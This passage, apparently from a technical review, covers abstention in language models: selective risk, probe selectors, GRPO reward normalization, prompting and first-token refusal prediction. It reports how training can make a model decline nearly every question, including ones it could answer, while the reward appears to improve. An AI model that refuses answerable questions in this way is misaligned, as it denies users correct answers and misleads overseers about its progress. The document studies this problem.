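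For example, a model might get 40 of 100 questions wrong. If it withholds 20 answers, 15 of them wrong, then $G_{\text{dis}} = 0.75$ and 25 of the remaining 80 answers are wrong, a risk of 31%. If training also corrects ten of those errors and makes two right answers wrong, then $G_{\text{ans}} = 8/80 = 0.10$ and the risk falls to 21%.

Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL with selection applied to the starting model's finished answers. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of short factual questions. For TruthRL, 84.3% of abstentions replaced a wrong answer. The share was 59.5% when selecting by the answer's average log-probability and 84.6% when selecting by semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, with an average $G_{\text{ans}}$ of 5 percentage points.

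The formula is exact, but it scores every abstention by the starting model's answer, because the answer the trained model would have given is unknown. If training taught a model a new fact and the model still abstained on that question, the abstention would count as correct. The measure may therefore overstate TruthRL's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Training for accuracy and selecting afterwards

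These results suggest training a model only to answer well and leaving abstention to a separate score. Zhang and colleagues did this by rewarding the model with +1 for right answers and −1 for everything else. They then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the finished response and withheld the answers the probe scored lowest. For each rival method, they set the probe's threshold to match that method's coverage. The table gives the selective risk averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

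| Rival method | Risk of the rival | Selection without accuracy training | Accuracy training, then selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL (three versions) | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Accuracy training followed by selection had a mean risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning and 9.4 points lower than UCPO. Selection without training the model itself also did better than R-Tuning and UCPO.

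The separate approach's advantage over TruthRL is fragile. It had a lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, but its average lead came entirely from the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, where it was 5 points better. On the other two models it was 0.3 points worse. With semantic entropy in place of the probe, the overall lead shrank to 0.2 points. The results show that good abstention on these questions doesn't require specialized abstention training, but they don't show that such training is harmful.

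Accuracy training can also weaken a model's confidence signals. In Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROCs of semantic entropy and other scores that need no training often fell substantially after this training. The AUROC of a probe retrained on the updated model stayed comparatively stable, so operators should refit the selector after each round of training.

None of these systems decided at the first decoding step. TruthRL and UCPO prompted the models to reason before giving a final answer or "I don't know", and Zhang and colleagues used the version of R-Tuning that states its certainty after the answer. The comparison therefore tests whether the model or a separate selector should decide, and only indirectly when to decide. The winning method needs a finished answer, so it doesn't reduce how much the model writes.

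### Why coverage gets stuck

Training determines the coverage of a model that writes "I don't know". A selector added afterwards can lower that coverage but can't raise it, because the model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

Zhang and colleagues trained separate TruthRL models with different rewards for abstaining and found almost no change in coverage in most cases. The models got +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one, and −0.5, 0 or +0.5 for abstaining. In principle, these abstention rewards imply confidence thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%, so retraining with a higher reward should have reduced coverage steeply.

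| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage, Qwen3-8B on PopQA | Coverage, Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions | Coverage, Llama 3.1 8B on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 20% | 52% | 38% |
| 0 | 50% | 20% | 51% | 43% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 19% | 47% | 46% |

Llama even answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher. In a further test, Qwen2.5-7B answered nearly every question when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. The share it answered dropped abruptly at −0.9 and changed little at higher rewards.

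The standard deviation in the GRPO formula probably explains this. Suppose four of five responses are wrong and one is an abstention. The abstention's advantage is 2 whether its reward is −0.9 or +0.5, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference. The push toward abstaining disappears only if the abstention's reward is exactly −1, the same as a wrong answer's. The size of the reward matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

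*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar effect for a model that seldom answers. If only one of the $G$ responses in a group is an answer, its advantage is $+\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is right and $-\sqrt{G-1}$ if it is wrong, however large the penalty for errors. Training then encourages the model to answer any question it gets right more than half the time. A penalty of 4.5 should make the model answer only when it is at least 82% confident, but here it has the same effect as a penalty of 1.

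They also describe a way for training to push a model into declining nearly everything. Let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ is a number that training adjusts. Every push on $v$ from the reward is proportional to

$$\sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v)).$$

This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. Developers usually add a penalty for differing from the original model, but the effect of that penalty is multiplied by the same factor. Once the model has almost stopped answering, both the reward and the penalty are too weak to make it answer more often again soon.

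If answering everything would lose points, training first makes the model less likely to answer every question, including those it could get right, because all questions share the model's parameters. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, which looks like progress. In an experiment by Che and colleagues, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped within ten training steps answering questions that it could still solve.

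They acknowledge that their proof covers simplified models, not an ordinary transformer (the type of network used in language models). The TruthRL models still answered between 19% and 92% of questions, so they had not collapsed in this way.

Several methods keep coverage adjustable. Che and colleagues train the model to answer every question and report its confidence, then apply a threshold only at deployment. In their experiments, this raised coverage, accuracy and calibration together. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the area under the risk–coverage curve as the training objective, so that the model learns to do well at every level of coverage instead of just one. With refusal tokens, an operator can adjust coverage by changing the threshold on the first token's probability.

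Prompting can change coverage without training, but the effect is hard to predict. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. On PopQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. They then asked the models to state their confidence, gave them principles such as telling the truth, and announced payoffs of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining. GPT-5 mini's coverage rose to 56%. Under these payoffs, a model should answer only when it is more than 70% confident, which should keep the share of wrong answers below 30%, but 35.5% of GPT-5 mini's answers were wrong.

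### When the first token means something else

A threshold on the first token works only if that token reflects the same choice in use as it did when the threshold was set. Adding or removing the chat template, the standard text that software wraps around a user's message, can change what the token reflects. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, asked small Qwen3 models to pick one of ten tools for a request, or none. Qwen3-4B's first token began a tool name 73% of the time without the template but only 17.5% of the time with it, because the model then tended to write a label such as "tool:" first.

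Another problem comes from output grammars, which are rules that limit which tokens the model may write, for instance so that other software can read the reply. If a grammar allows only numbers, a model can't answer the coke question with "I'm not certain", however likely that reply was.

Restricting a model's output with a grammar can make it abstain less often, even when the grammar allows abstention. Suppose a model gives 30% to "I", the start of "I don't need a tool", 15% to "search" and 10% to "None". A grammar that allows only tool names and "None" removes the "I", so the model picks "search", even though declining was more likely before the restriction. Lee included "None" among the options and ended each reply after one line. On requests that needed no tool, the smallest model's rate of correct abstention in English fell from 65% to 35.5%. On requests that did need one, its accuracy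 rose from 26% to 43%, so testing only those requests would have missed the drop in abstention.

In Korean, the same model's abstention rate barely changed overall because two large effects nearly cancelled out. Ending the reply after one line lowered correct abstention by 20 percentage points, and adding the grammar raised it by 19.5. Across all the models, most of the abstentions that the grammar restored had been unreadable replies rather than wrong decisions. An operator should therefore test the stopping rule and the grammar separately, and set the abstention threshold with both in place.

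Even in a model without special training, the first token's probabilities can show that a stock refusal is coming. *Do Stop Me Now* (Kainan and Zychlinski, 2025) recorded these probabilities for about 3,000 chats and classified each chat by its three nearest neighbors. The F1 score for refusals was about 0.99 for every model, including closed models that provide probabilities for only the top 20 tokens. The system can then stop after one generation step and send a prepared message or pass the request to a cheaper model.

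The test was fairly easy because the refusals came from plainly harmful requests and most of the other chats were ordinary conversation. Requests with missing material, such as "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence attached, also landed near the refusals. An operator who treats everything in that region as a safety refusal would turn away users who only forgot to paste their text. The classifier also predicts only whether the model will decline, so it can't detect when the model is about to answer the coke question with a wrong figure.

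For reasoning models, Kainan and Zychlinski inserted an empty reasoning trace and read the next token. Their result therefore shows what these models decide without reasoning first, and they may decide differently after a real trace.
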